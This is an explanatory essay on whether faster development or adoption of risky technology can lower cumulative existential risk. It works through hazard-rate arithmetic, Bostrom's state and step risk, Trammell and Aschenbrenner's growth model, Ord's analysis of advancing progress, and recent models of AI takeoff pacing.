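# Can faster adoption of a risky technology lower its total risk?

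## What does it mean for speed to lower total risk?

Some technologies could cause a disaster too large to repair. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are familiar examples, and many researchers now add advanced artificial intelligence. The worst of these dangers are called existential risks. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines existential risk as the risk that humanity dies out or suffers an equally total and permanent loss of welfare. Over the past several years, economists and philosophers have built models in which slowing down, the natural response to such a danger, makes disaster more likely because a slower society spends longer exposed to the danger.

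A faster path through a dangerous period can be riskier in every year and still be safer overall, because it ends sooner. Suppose a society must pass through a period of dangerous technology before it reaches a safe one. If it goes slowly, the period lasts 50 years, with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. If it goes fast, the period lasts only 20 years, but the yearly chance is 2 percent. After 20 years, the fast society has run a total risk of about 33 percent, against 18 percent for the slow society. But the fast society has then finished the passage, while the slow one has 30 years left, which bring its total to about 39 percent. These numbers are invented, and slightly different ones reverse the ranking. If going fast tripled the yearly risk instead of doubling it, the fast society's total would be about 46 percent.

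Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote an early formal model of the question, describes the same pattern in an essay for Works in Progress magazine. In his model, faster growth brings more danger at first, and even a few hundred years later the critics of growth would seem to have been right. This makes the claim hard to test, because both sides expect danger to rise in a fast-moving society and disagree about what happens afterward.

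### Hazard rate, cumulative risk and survival

The *hazard rate* is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that none has happened yet. The condition is needed because this kind of catastrophe can happen only once. The *cumulative risk*, X, is the hazard rate added up over time. It can be larger than 1, so it is not a probability. Over each short interval, the probability of having survived so far falls by a fraction equal to the hazard rate times the interval's length. Compounding these reductions gives a *survival probability* of e^(−X), so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−X).

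In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a model of AI regulation, the economist Gan (2026) gives two conversions between X and the probability of catastrophe. A hazard rate of 0.01 a month adds up to an X of 0.12 over a year, or a probability of about 11 percent. An X of 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4, corresponds to a probability of 75 percent. X and the probability are nearly equal for small risks but not for large ones. Halving X from 1.386, for example, lowers the probability only from 75 percent to 50 percent. Lowering X always lowers the probability, so a modeler can work with X, which is easier to add up.

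X can also grow without limit. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, X rises by 1 every thousand years, and the chance of catastrophe in the first thousand years is 63 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a society has some chance of never suffering the catastrophe only if X stays finite over all future time, which roughly means that the hazard rate has to fall toward zero.

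### Danger from staying and danger from moving

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. A *state risk* builds up with each year spent in some condition. A *transition risk* comes from making a change and ends once the change is complete. Bostrom called the second kind "step risk"; *a simple model of agi deployment risk* credits the term "transition risk" to Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*.

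A house with faulty wiring carries two kinds of risk. The chance of a fire grows with each month someone lives there, which is a state risk. Rewiring the house is also dangerous, but the electrician faces that danger only once, whether the job happens this year or next. Bostrom illustrated the first kind with a soldier whose chance of being shot grows with every minute he keeps his head above the parapet, and the second with a person crossing a minefield, who does not halve the danger by running twice as fast.

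A single technology can carry both step risk, which comes from a transition and ends with it, and state risk, which accrues for as long as a condition lasts. Before the first nuclear test, in New Mexico, some of the physicists worried that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. That was a step risk, and it ended with the test. The arsenals that followed are a state risk that has been accruing ever since. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the distinction, is therefore too simple when it classes natural dangers such as asteroids as state risks and suggests that man-made ones are mostly step risks. Much of the disagreement about speed is about how much of each kind of risk a technology carries.

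Some models of 2026 put both into one formula. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the hazard rate at a capability level F, before any allowance for safety research, is

h(F) + k(F) × (the speed at which F rises).

The term h(F) is the state risk per month. A slower developer accumulates more of this risk because it spends more months at each level. The other term is the transition risk, whose total doesn't depend on speed, because moving twice as fast doubles the hazard but halves its duration. This assumes that k is the same at any speed. Both papers start from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe for AI development without any pacing, and both assign half of the cumulative hazard to each source. The 75 percent is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured either that figure or the even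 split.

### Four things that a slowdown can mean

People who argue about slowing a technology often have different policies in mind. A society might reach every level of technology in the same order but later. Acceleration means reaching the same levels sooner. A society might also pause and then resume from the same place, or stagnate, staying at one level for good. Or it might keep developing the technology while limiting its use.

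Some proposals are hard to classify as either a pause or stagnation. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI under a treaty of unlimited duration. The unlimited duration suggests stagnation, but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that they seem to want superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) to arrive eventually, after a presumably very long delay, which would make the ban a pause. Bostrom's own preferred policy in many of the cases he considers, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to speed up development and then briefly hold back full deployment.

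The table below shows how the four policies affect the two kinds of risk, again leaving aside safety research. The first two rows follow Gan's accounting.

| Policy | State risk | Transition risk |
|---|---|---|
| Slower movement | More, because every level lasts longer | Unchanged, if the danger of an advance does not depend on its speed |
| Pause | Continues at the level where the pause began | None during the pause; it returns when the advance resumes |
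| Stagnation | Continues without end | None, since no further advances come |
| Limit on use | Lower, if the danger comes from use | Unchanged, if the danger comes from research |

We can infer little about the other rows from a result about one. Stagnation at any positive hazard rate ends in catastrophe sooner or later, but that doesn't make a short pause reckless. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, a one-year pause adds 0.001 to X, which any moderate improvement in safety could offset. Similarly, Bostrom thought when he wrote *Superintelligence* that a decade's delay at that stage would add very little state risk, and that the extra time to prepare might do a lot of good.

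### Why development and adoption must be kept apart

Development is the growth of what is technically possible. Adoption, or deployment, is how much of it people use. The two often rise together, and in casual argument "speed" covers both, but a society can push them in opposite directions. For example, one rule that Gan studies would pause an AI company's research and have it use all of its computing power to serve customers, so development would stop while use grew.

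Trammell and Aschenbrenner express the difference with two variables. A is the level of technology, and x is a number between 0 and 1 that society chooses, so that consumption is A × x. An x below 1 can represent a ban on adopting some risky production process, or money spent on safety instead of consumption. In their main example, the hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β, with β larger than both α and 1. The hazard rate therefore rises with either variable when the other is held fixed. If β were 2, halving x at a given A would cut the hazard rate to a quarter.

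They argue that faster growth in A usually lowers cumulative risk, partly because a richer society chooses a lower x. Restraint in adoption is therefore one of the ways faster development becomes safe, so citing the paper in favor of adopting everything faster nearly reverses its argument.

Which of the two speeds matters more depends on where the danger comes from. The risk of extreme climate change depends on use, because it rises with how much fuel the whole world burns. A pathogen that escapes from the laboratory that made it can cause harm even if nobody else has adopted the technology. In Aschenbrenner's early model the danger comes from consumption, though he grants in Works in Progress that one could instead trace it to the development process. A case for faster adoption also needs to explain how adoption would lower risk. For example, wider use might reveal faults early, or the new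 technology might replace something worse. The exposure argument alone does not explain this, because a technology that people adopt sooner may simply be in use for longer.

### Lower risk, or a risk worth taking?

The claim that speed lowers the probability of catastrophe is also easily confused with the claim that speed is worth its dangers, but a person can hold either without the other. If speed lowers the risk, even someone who cares only about survival should want it. Someone who thinks speed raises the risk may still want it for the medicine and wealth it would bring, and must then decide how much danger those benefits justify.

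Most of the economics of dangerous technology is about whether the benefits are worth the risk. Charles Jones's 2024 work, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe it, explores how to trade AI development against AI risk "assuming the tradeoff exists." *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, judging by its title, addresses the same kind of question. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) assumes that faster growth in a world run by unsafe AI raises the extinction hazard, and its answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If it loses value fast enough, the planner in the model accepts very little extinction risk, however much growth is on offer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers science as a whole, and compares the world as it is with one that pauses science and so gives up some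 of the decline in mortality.

Launching a risky technology can raise the life expectancy of people now alive without making extinction less likely. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares humanity to a heart patient deciding on a dangerous operation, and counts only the interests of people now alive. In its simplest case, the choice is to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have about 40 more years to live on average. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom supposes, medicine could extend that to about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability p of killing everyone, life expectancy rises as long as (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any p below about 97 percent. This argument could justify a launch with a 90 percent chance of extinction, so it doesn't show that launching lowers extinction risk. In the forum version of the paper, Bostrom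 explains that he had also planned to analyze the timing that minimizes existential risk, but set it aside for future work.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the revised version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth paper, connects the two questions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that the existing literature treats technological stagnation as perfectly safe, and so assumes a tradeoff between growth and safety. They argue that if some risky technology already exists, the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically above zero. Below that rate, faster growth improves both consumption and safety, so the benefits of growth have to be weighed against its danger only above it.

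### Where the argument came from

The worry that growth endangers survival is older than any of these models; Trammell and Aschenbrenner date it at least to the Club of Rome's 1972 report on the limits to growth. The case for speed grew out of a different idea, which Carl Sagan called the "time of perils", that danger is unusually high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives long enough. In 2003 Bostrom argued that even a very long delay could be right if it lowered existential risk. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he also wrote that state risks favor acceleration, provided that there is a realistic prospect of reaching an era in which danger is much lower. He did not press this case for speed, because he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself. A discussion in *Superintelligence 27*, from an online reading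 group on the book, disputes that judgment.

Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019) turned the remark into a growth model in which society divides its workers and scientists between consumption and safety. The draft, which he marked "preliminary," drew on earlier economics about pollution and about how much people will pay to stay alive. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford issued it as a working paper in 2020, but its page for the paper now presents a later one that Aschenbrenner wrote with Trammell. The joint paper, dated December 2024 and revised a year later, has the same title but a different model.

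Meanwhile, other writers had applied the question to AI alone. Bostrom's short history of the literature includes a minimal timing model by Binder from 2021. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) and Jones's 2024 paper on AI and growth followed. The 2026 models by Gan and others continue this work, but on a much shorter timescale than the original argument. Aschenbrenner was thinking in centuries, while Gan's takeoff period, from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything, lasts 18 months at full speed.

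## When does passing through a dangerous period faster lower the total?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner open their 2024 paper with a model that contains no government, no safety budget and no choices. The hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, which rises continuously and without limit. These assumptions are hard to accept, but given them, one line of calculus shows that moving faster never makes catastrophe more likely, and makes it less likely whenever survival is possible.

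### Adding up risk by level instead of by year

A level of technology, A, includes everything people know how to do at that point, both harmful and protective. For example, a society may know how to engineer pathogens and also how to detect new diseases and make vaccines against them. The hazard rate, δ(A), is the net effect of these abilities, and it may rise or fall from one level to the next.

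Instead of adding up the hazard year by year to find the cumulative risk X, one can go through the levels. Let Ȧ be the speed of technology, in levels per year. A society that crosses a small range of levels dA takes dA/Ȧ years to do it, and in that time it runs a risk of δ(A) × dA/Ȧ. Adding this up over all levels must give the same total as adding up over all years:

X = ∫ δ(A_t) dt = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA.

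Speed appears only in the denominator of the second integral. Doubling the speed at some level halves the risk the society runs there and leaves the risk at every other level unchanged. So increasing the speed at any level lowers X, as long as X was finite. This is true even when the hazard is rising, because the society was going to pass through the greater danger anyway.

### A passage in two stages

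Suppose technology has to pass through two stages before it becomes safe. At the slow speed, the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year for 50 years, then 1 percent a year for another 50, and then zero. The first stage adds 0.05 to X and the second adds 0.5, so X is 0.55 and the probability of catastrophe is 42 percent. At double the speed, each stage lasts 25 years, so X falls to 0.275 and the probability of catastrophe falls to 24 percent.

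A third society might stay in the first stage permanently, with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. The table gives the probability that each society has suffered a catastrophe by a given year.

| Years from now | Slow path | Fast path | Stagnation in the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 5% | 24% | 5% |
| 75 | 26% | 24% | 7% |
| 100 | 42% | 24% | 10% |
| 275 | 42% | 24% | 24% |
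| 550 | 42% | 24% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 42% | 24% | 63% |

The three societies face the same risk for the first 25 years. The fast society then enters the dangerous stage, and for the next 25 years its hazard rate is ten times that of the other two. By year 50, its cumulative risk is 24 percent, compared with 5 percent for each of the others. The slow society's cumulative risk overtakes the fast society's halfway through year 73, and the stagnant society's does so after 275 years.

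### Booms, leaps and standstills

In this model, an acceleration is a gain that society keeps. A boom that later fades can either raise or lower the total. Suppose a society early in the first stage spends one year at the second stage's level of technology, then loses it and returns to its old schedule. That year adds 0.01 to X instead of 0.001, so X rises by 0.009, and society must still go through the whole dangerous period later. A slump can lower the total. If a society in the second stage falls back to the first stage's level for a year and then returns to where it would have been without the slump, X drops by 0.009. In general, a temporary shift changes X by the difference between the two hazard rates multiplied by the time the shift lasts.

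If society leaps forward and keeps its lead, it avoids the hazard of the years it skips, so the benefit depends on how dangerous those years would have been. Skipping ten years of the second stage reduces X by 0.1 and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 42 to 36 percent. Skipping ten years of the first stage reduces X by only 0.01, which barely changes the probability. Likewise, doubling the speed for one year removes one year's worth of the current hazard.

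The argument for hurrying is strong only where the hazard is already high. In the baseline of *Agreements Have a Clock*, for example, three quarters of the cumulative hazard of AI development falls in the last three months of a full-speed takeoff. Skipping everything before those months would remove at most a quarter of the total.

Stagnation, the extreme case of slowing down, eventually ends in catastrophe at any positive hazard rate, because the cumulative hazard X never stops growing. Going back to a safer age would not help unless that age had no hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate may well have been much lower then, but the survivors would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs, dirty industrialization and biological hazards again. After enough replays, one would presumably end in catastrophe.

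"Sooner or later" can be a very long time, though. A society that stagnates at hazard h takes X/h years to accumulate the same risk as a passage with cumulative risk X. In the two-stage example, that is 0.275/0.001, or 275 years. A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that if society now stands at low risk in front of a very high peak, stagnation might be better than speeding over it. For example, if the second stage had a hazard of 10 percent a year instead of 1 percent, the fast path would have a 92 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and stagnation would take about 2,500 years to become equally dangerous. The fast path would still have the lower total risk over an infinite future, but few people would choose it for that reason.

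It is also unclear how far the hazard would fall if technology stopped advancing. Commenters on Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the forum post that introduced his 2019 draft, disagreed about this. One expected a large drop because nobody would be inventing new dangers. The commenter started from Toby Ord's estimate, in *The Precipice*, of a roughly 19 percent chance of man-made existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Subtracting the risk from advanced AI and unforeseen technologies, and part of the risk from engineered pandemics, the commenter arrived at between 0.3 and 4 percent.

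Another commenter replied that Ord's figure is mostly about technologies that people will develop later in the century, so it doesn't measure today's hazard. If today's hazard is 1 percent a century, and most of that comes from existing nuclear stockpiles and an already unstable climate, stopping growth might lower it only to 0.8 percent.

Both sets of numbers are guesses, but the reply is right that halting technology avoids future dangers and leaves the present ones in place. On these numbers, though, escaping stagnation doesn't look urgent. If the whole remaining passage to safety carried a 19 percent risk (an X of 0.21), stagnation, at a risk of 0.8 percent a century, would take about 2,600 years to match it.

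This argument assumes that a stagnant society also stops getting better at protecting itself. If safety work continues during the halt, the hazard can keep falling, which changes the calculation of total risk.

### How far ahead to look

How the three societies rank for survival depends on how far ahead one looks. Over 50 years, the slow path and stagnation are both much safer than the fast path. Over a century, the fast path is safer than the slow one, but stagnation is safer than either. The fast path is the safest of the three only over periods longer than 275 years.

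In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that in their model, concern for the short term can motivate slowing down. A person with 50 years left to live who cared only about avoiding death in a catastrophe would want the slow path, which would leave most of the danger to people not yet born. This reverses a familiar association, since people who worry about distant generations often ask for caution with new technology, while people impatient for its benefits ask for speed.

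The long time horizon was one of the first things readers of Aschenbrenner's post questioned. One commenter noted that the graphs in his draft covered hundreds of years, while people who discuss AI usually have 20 to 100 years in mind. Another replied that different parameter values would compress the same curve into decades, but conceded that if AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, the long-run benefits of faster growth might never come.

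Both points are fair, and they suggest that whether a society gets through its dangerous period within the time one cares about matters more than the number of years. In Gan's model, a full-speed AI takeoff lasts 18 months, so nearly everyone alive has a long enough horizon to count all of it. Almost nobody's horizon is long enough for a general argument about economic growth over centuries, unless they also care about people who will live long after them.

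### What if the danger never falls?

In the two-stage example, the hazard ends at zero, and the fast society faces less total risk because it reaches that point sooner. The model doesn't guarantee this decline to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that if technology has so far raised the hazard rate, it may seem naive to expect the relationship to reverse. They also agree with the philosopher David Thorstad that writers on the "time of perils" have mostly asserted it without a strong defense. Their own defense is that a richer society may be willing to pay for more safety.

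The hazard also has to fall fast enough. If it declines in proportion to t^(−κ), where t is time, X is finite only when κ is greater than 1. When κ equals 1, X grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes keep the total hazard from falling to zero, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner set these aside and count a society as surviving if it avoids destroying itself. They cite an estimate that the natural hazard is below one in 870,000 a year, which is negligible compared with the rates in these examples.

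Other economists have modeled futures in which the premise fails. In one case in *The Economics of p(doom)*, the extinction hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so it rises by the same amount every year as consumption grows exponentially. In another, the hazard levels off at a positive rate. X is infinite in both cases. Gan makes a milder change, testing versions in which some state risk continues after the AI takeoff ends. In one version, this continuing risk accounts for a quarter of the cumulative hazard at full speed.

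If X is infinite, the probability of catastrophe is 1, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that. A permanent acceleration sometimes can, depending on its form. Doubling the speed forever halves X, which leaves it infinite, but an acceleration that keeps growing can make X finite. Suppose the hazard rate is 1/A. If A grows in proportion to time, the hazard falls like 1/t, and catastrophe is still certain. If A grows with the square of time, the hazard falls like 1/t² and, starting from t = 1, X is exactly 1, so the society has a 37 percent chance of never suffering the catastrophe.

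These results imply that speed improves the odds of survival if the danger will eventually fall fast enough, and can't worsen them if it won't. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives indefinitely should therefore want speed even if a safe future is unlikely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't find this argument very satisfying, and describe it as accelerating in the "blind hope" that the trend will reverse.

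The argument leaves out when the catastrophe comes. If the hazard after the second stage of the two-stage example were 2 percent a year forever, catastrophe would be certain on every path. The slow society would last about 115 years on average, the fast one about 84, and one that stopped in the first stage 1,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten a civilization's life expectancy where the hazard settles at a positive rate.

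How much this matters depends on what one values. Under the forum post on the draft, a reader asked whether we shouldn't care about the expected number of lives instead of the chance of lasting forever, since a civilization that is bound to end might still last for tens of millions of years. Aschenbrenner answered that worlds in which humanity survives for a very long time seem dramatically more valuable than any world in which catastrophe is inevitable, but that he wanted to think more about doomed worlds with a fairly long future ahead of them. His answer is weak on this point because, if there is a good chance that we live in such a world, we have to weigh the years lost to acceleration against the improved odds in the worlds where safety is possible.

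### Everything together, along one path

The change of variables also requires everything that affects the hazard to move with the single variable A, so an acceleration must bring forward vaccines, treaties and competent regulators along with the dangerous inventions. Suppose instead that the danger in the two-stage example ends in year 100, because some protective institution takes that long to build however fast technology moves. The fast society then spends 25 years in the first stage and 75 in the second. Its X is 0.775, which gives it a 54 percent chance of catastrophe, so the slow society, at 42 percent, is now safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner construct a similar case in which faster technology reduces the probability of survival from a positive number to zero.

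The theorem applies only to a "perfectly balanced acceleration", and real policies rarely speed up everything equally. A tax break for research, a cheaper computer chip or a looser rule on clinical trials will each push some fields ahead of others.

The path also has to stay the same. In the example, every society passes through the same levels in the same order, with the same hazard at each, and only the speed differs. Haste might make a level more dangerous or lead people to a worse version of a technology. A reader of Aschenbrenner's draft compared the problem to whether one should walk or run through the rain. Running keeps a person drier if the rain is falling, but if the drops were hanging motionless in the air, the runner would hit just as many as the walker. The model without policy assumes that risk is like falling rain and builds up with the time spent at each level.

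Comparing speeds also doesn't show whether speed is the best thing to change. A commenter under *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* noted that people concerned about existential risk mostly try to flatten the curve by spending more on safety, rather than slow growth. In the two-stage example, halving the hazard of the second stage while keeping the slow speed gives an X of 0.3 and a 26 percent chance of catastrophe. That is almost as good as doubling the speed of everything, and it does not put the society through a dangerous period 25 years early.

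### When advancing progress also advances the end

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord asks how much good it would do to move all of civilization one year ahead, so that science, the economy, institutions and morals all reach each stage a year sooner. The standard case for progress is that if life tends to get better over time, people at almost any date would be better off than they would have been without the advance. Ord objects that this argument leaves out the eventual end of civilization.

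Humanity might end on a fixed date, for instance when an asteroid strikes or the sun burns out, which economists call an *exogenous* end. Speeding up progress by a year would then replace one year at today's quality of life with one year at the final quality, which may be far higher. But if the end is *endogenous*, meaning that progress itself causes it, as it would if some future invention inevitably destroyed its inventors, then the end also comes a year sooner. People lose a year at today's quality and get nothing in exchange. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, which gets the listener to the great songs sooner but leaves one fewer song to hear.

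In the chapter *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord writes v₀ for the value of a year now and v_τ for the value of a year at the end. An advance of a small time δt is worth about (v_τ − v₀) × δt if the end is fixed, and −v₀ × δt if the end comes earlier by the same amount. Suppose final years are ten times as good as present ones. A one-year advance then gains the value of nine present years if the end is fixed and loses the value of one if it isn't, so the advance breaks even if there is a 10 percent chance that the end is fixed. Ord regards the possibility of a fixed end as a promising way to rescue the case for progress.

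A permanent increase in speed has higher stakes than a one-time advance. If everything happens 1 percent faster forever and humanity's end comes correspondingly sooner, every period of the future is about 1 percent shorter, and humanity loses about 1 percent of all the value it would have had. However, Ord doubts that many events change the speed permanently. People invented agriculture independently in at least five places, so the first group to do so probably only brought forward a change that was coming anyway.

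Ord's endogenous case is compatible with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result, even though the danger comes from technology in both, because advancing progress shifts a different curve in each. In Ord's case it shifts humanity's *survival curve*, so the chance of living to see any given level of technology stays the same and only the date changes. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model it shifts the *hazard curve*, which removes the danger that would have fallen in the skipped year and slightly raises the chance of reaching every later level. Ord describes the hazard curve shift as a third possibility in a note, and matches it to Bostrom's state risk and the survival curve shift to Bostrom's transition risk. He adds that skipping the next stretch of risk could make an advance worthwhile again, even if all later danger also comes sooner.

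Combining the two accounts gives a break-even point. Let h be the present hazard rate, V the expected value of the whole future, and v₀ the value of a year at today's quality of life. For each year skipped, moving ahead by a short time loses v₀ but avoids a risk h of losing V, a gain of h × V. Moving ahead is therefore worthwhile if V is more than v₀/h. With a hazard of 1 percent a year, the future must be worth more than 100 years at today's quality of life, and with a hazard of 0.1 percent, more than 1,000. If the world never gets safer or better, V equals v₀/h and moving ahead gains nothing. Even a tiny present hazard is enough to make moving ahead worthwhile in a world that will become safe and last for a million years.

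Ord argues that the past benefits of progress cannot show that it is good overall, because we cannot tell from rising living standards whether progress is also bringing humanity's end closer. He does not claim that progress is bad, and he notes that his argument does not challenge the view that progress is better than stasis. He is open to the idea that progress could lengthen humanity's future by protecting it, but he sees little scope for protection against natural threats, since the fossil record suggests that they carry less than a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction per century. Any danger that faster progress could help humanity escape would therefore have to be mostly man-made and come from things that already exist, such as nuclear arsenals, not from the discoveries that faster progress would bring forward.

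## Why would danger fall as societies grow richer?

Moving quickly through a dangerous period helps only if a safer one follows, and economists have reason to expect one. People who are short of food and shelter will accept a good deal of danger to get more of them. As people grow richer, they gain less from additional consumption and have a better life to lose, so they will pay more to stay alive. If governments act on these preferences, economic growth might first raise the danger by producing hazardous technologies and later lower it as governments restrict them.

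In an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), Aschenbrenner explains that people value life more as they grow richer and shift resources to safety, so faster growth makes this happen sooner. In his earlier 2019 draft, the hazard rate rises and then falls for what he calls moderate parameters. This pattern is called an *existential risk Kuznets curve*, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested in the 1950s that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. Other economists later proposed the same pattern for pollution, called the "environmental Kuznets curve."

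In that draft, a larger economy is more dangerous in any given year, other things equal. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* contrasts this with a 2016 model by Charles Jones, in which growth does no harm in itself and only takes inventors' time away from safety.

### One planner, one choice

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's joint model is simpler than the draft. A single planner acts for all of society and chooses only how much of the available technology to use at each date. The formulas and simulation here come from the December 2024 version of their paper. In the December 2025 revision, they say development can lower risk indirectly in two ways, through the Kuznets curve and by bringing forward technological solutions.

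That choice is the variable x, and consumption, C, is again A × x. Technology, A, grows at a constant rate g whatever the planner does. In full, the hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall scale. The exponent α measures how steeply danger rises with technology if policy stays the same, and β measures how steeply it falls when society gives up consumption.

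The planner's preferences depend on a number γ, the curvature of utility. The utility of consuming C is (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or the logarithm of C if γ is 1. The higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1.5, doubling consumption makes each further unit worth about 35 percent as much as before. Death has a utility of zero, so life at a C of 1 is no better than death.

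The planner also discounts future well-being at a rate ρ. In the simulation this is 2 percent a year, so well-being a century from now counts for about 14 percent as much as well-being today. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the planner caring unusually about distant generations.

### Why the planner takes every risk and then stops

Write v for the value that the planner places on the whole future, given that society has survived so far. Giving up 1 percent of consumption costs her an amount of utility proportional to C^(1−γ). It also lowers the hazard by about β percent, which is worth β × δ × v on the same scale. Whenever she holds x below 1, she balances the two:

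C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v.

At a low level of technology, the left side is larger even when x is 1, because the hazard is small, the future isn't yet worth much, and people badly need the consumption. So she allows every technology in full as it arrives, and the hazard rises at the rate α × g.

As technology grows, the hazard and the value of the future both rise. If γ is above 1, the utility lost by giving up 1 percent of consumption falls. At some date, that loss equals the benefit of lowering the hazard. From then on, she lowers x steadily, and the hazard falls.

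The hazard keeps falling because v is bounded. When γ is above 1, utility can't exceed 1/(γ − 1), so v can't exceed 1/(ρ(γ − 1)). Once v is close to that limit, the equation implies that the hazard falls along with C^(1−γ), which shrinks toward zero as consumption grows. Consumption keeps growing because x falls more slowly than A rises.

The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, shows the same mechanism. In the simulation, a year of life today is worth about four years' consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the starting level of technology to produce this ratio, which is close to Peter Klenow and colleagues' estimate of about five for the United States in 2019. If consumption quadrupled, the formula would value a year of life at about ten years' consumption at the new, higher level. The planner would then give up a much larger share of consumption for the same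 reduction in danger.

### What has to be true for the danger to fall

The result requires β to be greater than α. Replacing x with C/A turns the hazard into δ̄ × A^(α−β) × C^β. If a society holds consumption (C) constant and devotes everything new to safety, with α at 1 and β at 2, each doubling of technology (A) halves the hazard. If β equals α, the hazard stays constant, and if β is smaller, the hazard rises. In either case, catastrophe is avoidable only by cutting consumption to zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner count as another way of destroying civilization, and the speed of growth makes no difference to long-run survival.

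The model assumes that people can reduce danger by giving up consumption, which fits some dangers better than others. People can leave coal in the ground, so consuming less reliably limits the harm from burning it. But if a few people with a cheap laboratory could make a pathogen that kills everyone, forgoing most of the benefits of biotechnology might not stop them. The model also requires β to be greater than 1, so that safety measures have diminishing returns.

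The chance of surviving forever is positive only if γ is greater than 1. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep the cumulative risk X finite. When γ is below 1, extra consumption loses value so slowly that the planner never cuts the hazard to zero. With γ at 0.5 and the simulation's other values unchanged, the hazard settles at 0.5 percent a year, about five times the simulation's level for today. At that γ, a year of life is never worth more than two years' consumption, however rich people become.

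Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a γ of 1.5, which they describe as a central estimate in macroeconomics. Such estimates come from how people save, invest and work, so applying them to a society many times richer than any that has existed means extrapolating far beyond the data. A small error could matter, because in their model catastrophe is certain at a γ of 0.9, while lasting safety is possible at 1.1.

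Technology also has to grow fast enough, and exponential growth at any positive rate is sufficient. If technology instead grew as a power of time, t^k, then k would have to be greater than 5 with the simulation's other values.

In a more general version of the model, consumption can eventually stop growing even as technology keeps advancing, because controls on use become so strict that new inventions no longer make people better off. Trammell and Aschenbrenner remark that calls for an "end to growth" may be compatible with the model in this sense. But consumption must usually keep growing for the hazard to fall to zero, because otherwise the planner still wants more consumption enough to accept some danger for it.

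### A path with numbers

The simulation in the December 2024 version sets ρ = 0.02, γ = 1.5, the growth rate g = 0.02, α = 1 and β = 2. Year 0 is 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and year 75 is the present. In the simulation, the hazard today is about 0.1 percent a year, and the probability that the catastrophe never happens from today onward is about 65 percent.

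Solving the formulas with these values gives roughly the path below. The last column shows what the hazard would be if society always used its technology in full.

| Years from now | Technology (today = 1) | Share in use, x | Consumption (today = 1) | Hazard per year | Hazard per year if x stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.18% | 0.18% |
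| 100 | 7.4 | 0.39 | 2.9 | 0.12% | 0.8% |
| 200 | 55 | 0.11 | 6.3 | 0.08% | 5.9% |

At present, the planner would lose more than twice as much by giving up the first 1 percent of consumption as she would gain in safety. In about 25 years, the loss and the gain become equal, and the hazard peaks.

In this example, the "time of perils" lasts for centuries, longer than the name suggests. The hazard takes about a century after its peak to return to today's level, and in the long run it drops by 0.4 percent a year, which halves it about every 170 years. Less than a tenth of the remaining cumulative risk comes before the peak, and more than two fifths comes over 200 years from now.

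Suppose that technology suddenly jumped forward by ten years, a very large gain of about 22 percent. X would fall by about 0.011, the hazard of the ten years that society skips, and the probability of survival would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points.

A longer acceleration also affects policy through expectations. If the planner knows that growth will be faster, she values the future more and, once she has begun to restrict use, makes policy stricter even before the extra wealth arrives. This can't happen yet in the simulation, because she isn't restricting anything.

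The 65 percent is not a forecast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner took today's hazard from a much-cited figure in Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change, and chose β and the other hazard parameters partly so that the curve would peak at a convenient place on the graph. But the simulation does show that ordinary values for growth, impatience and curvature can produce a hazard that rises for generations and then falls.

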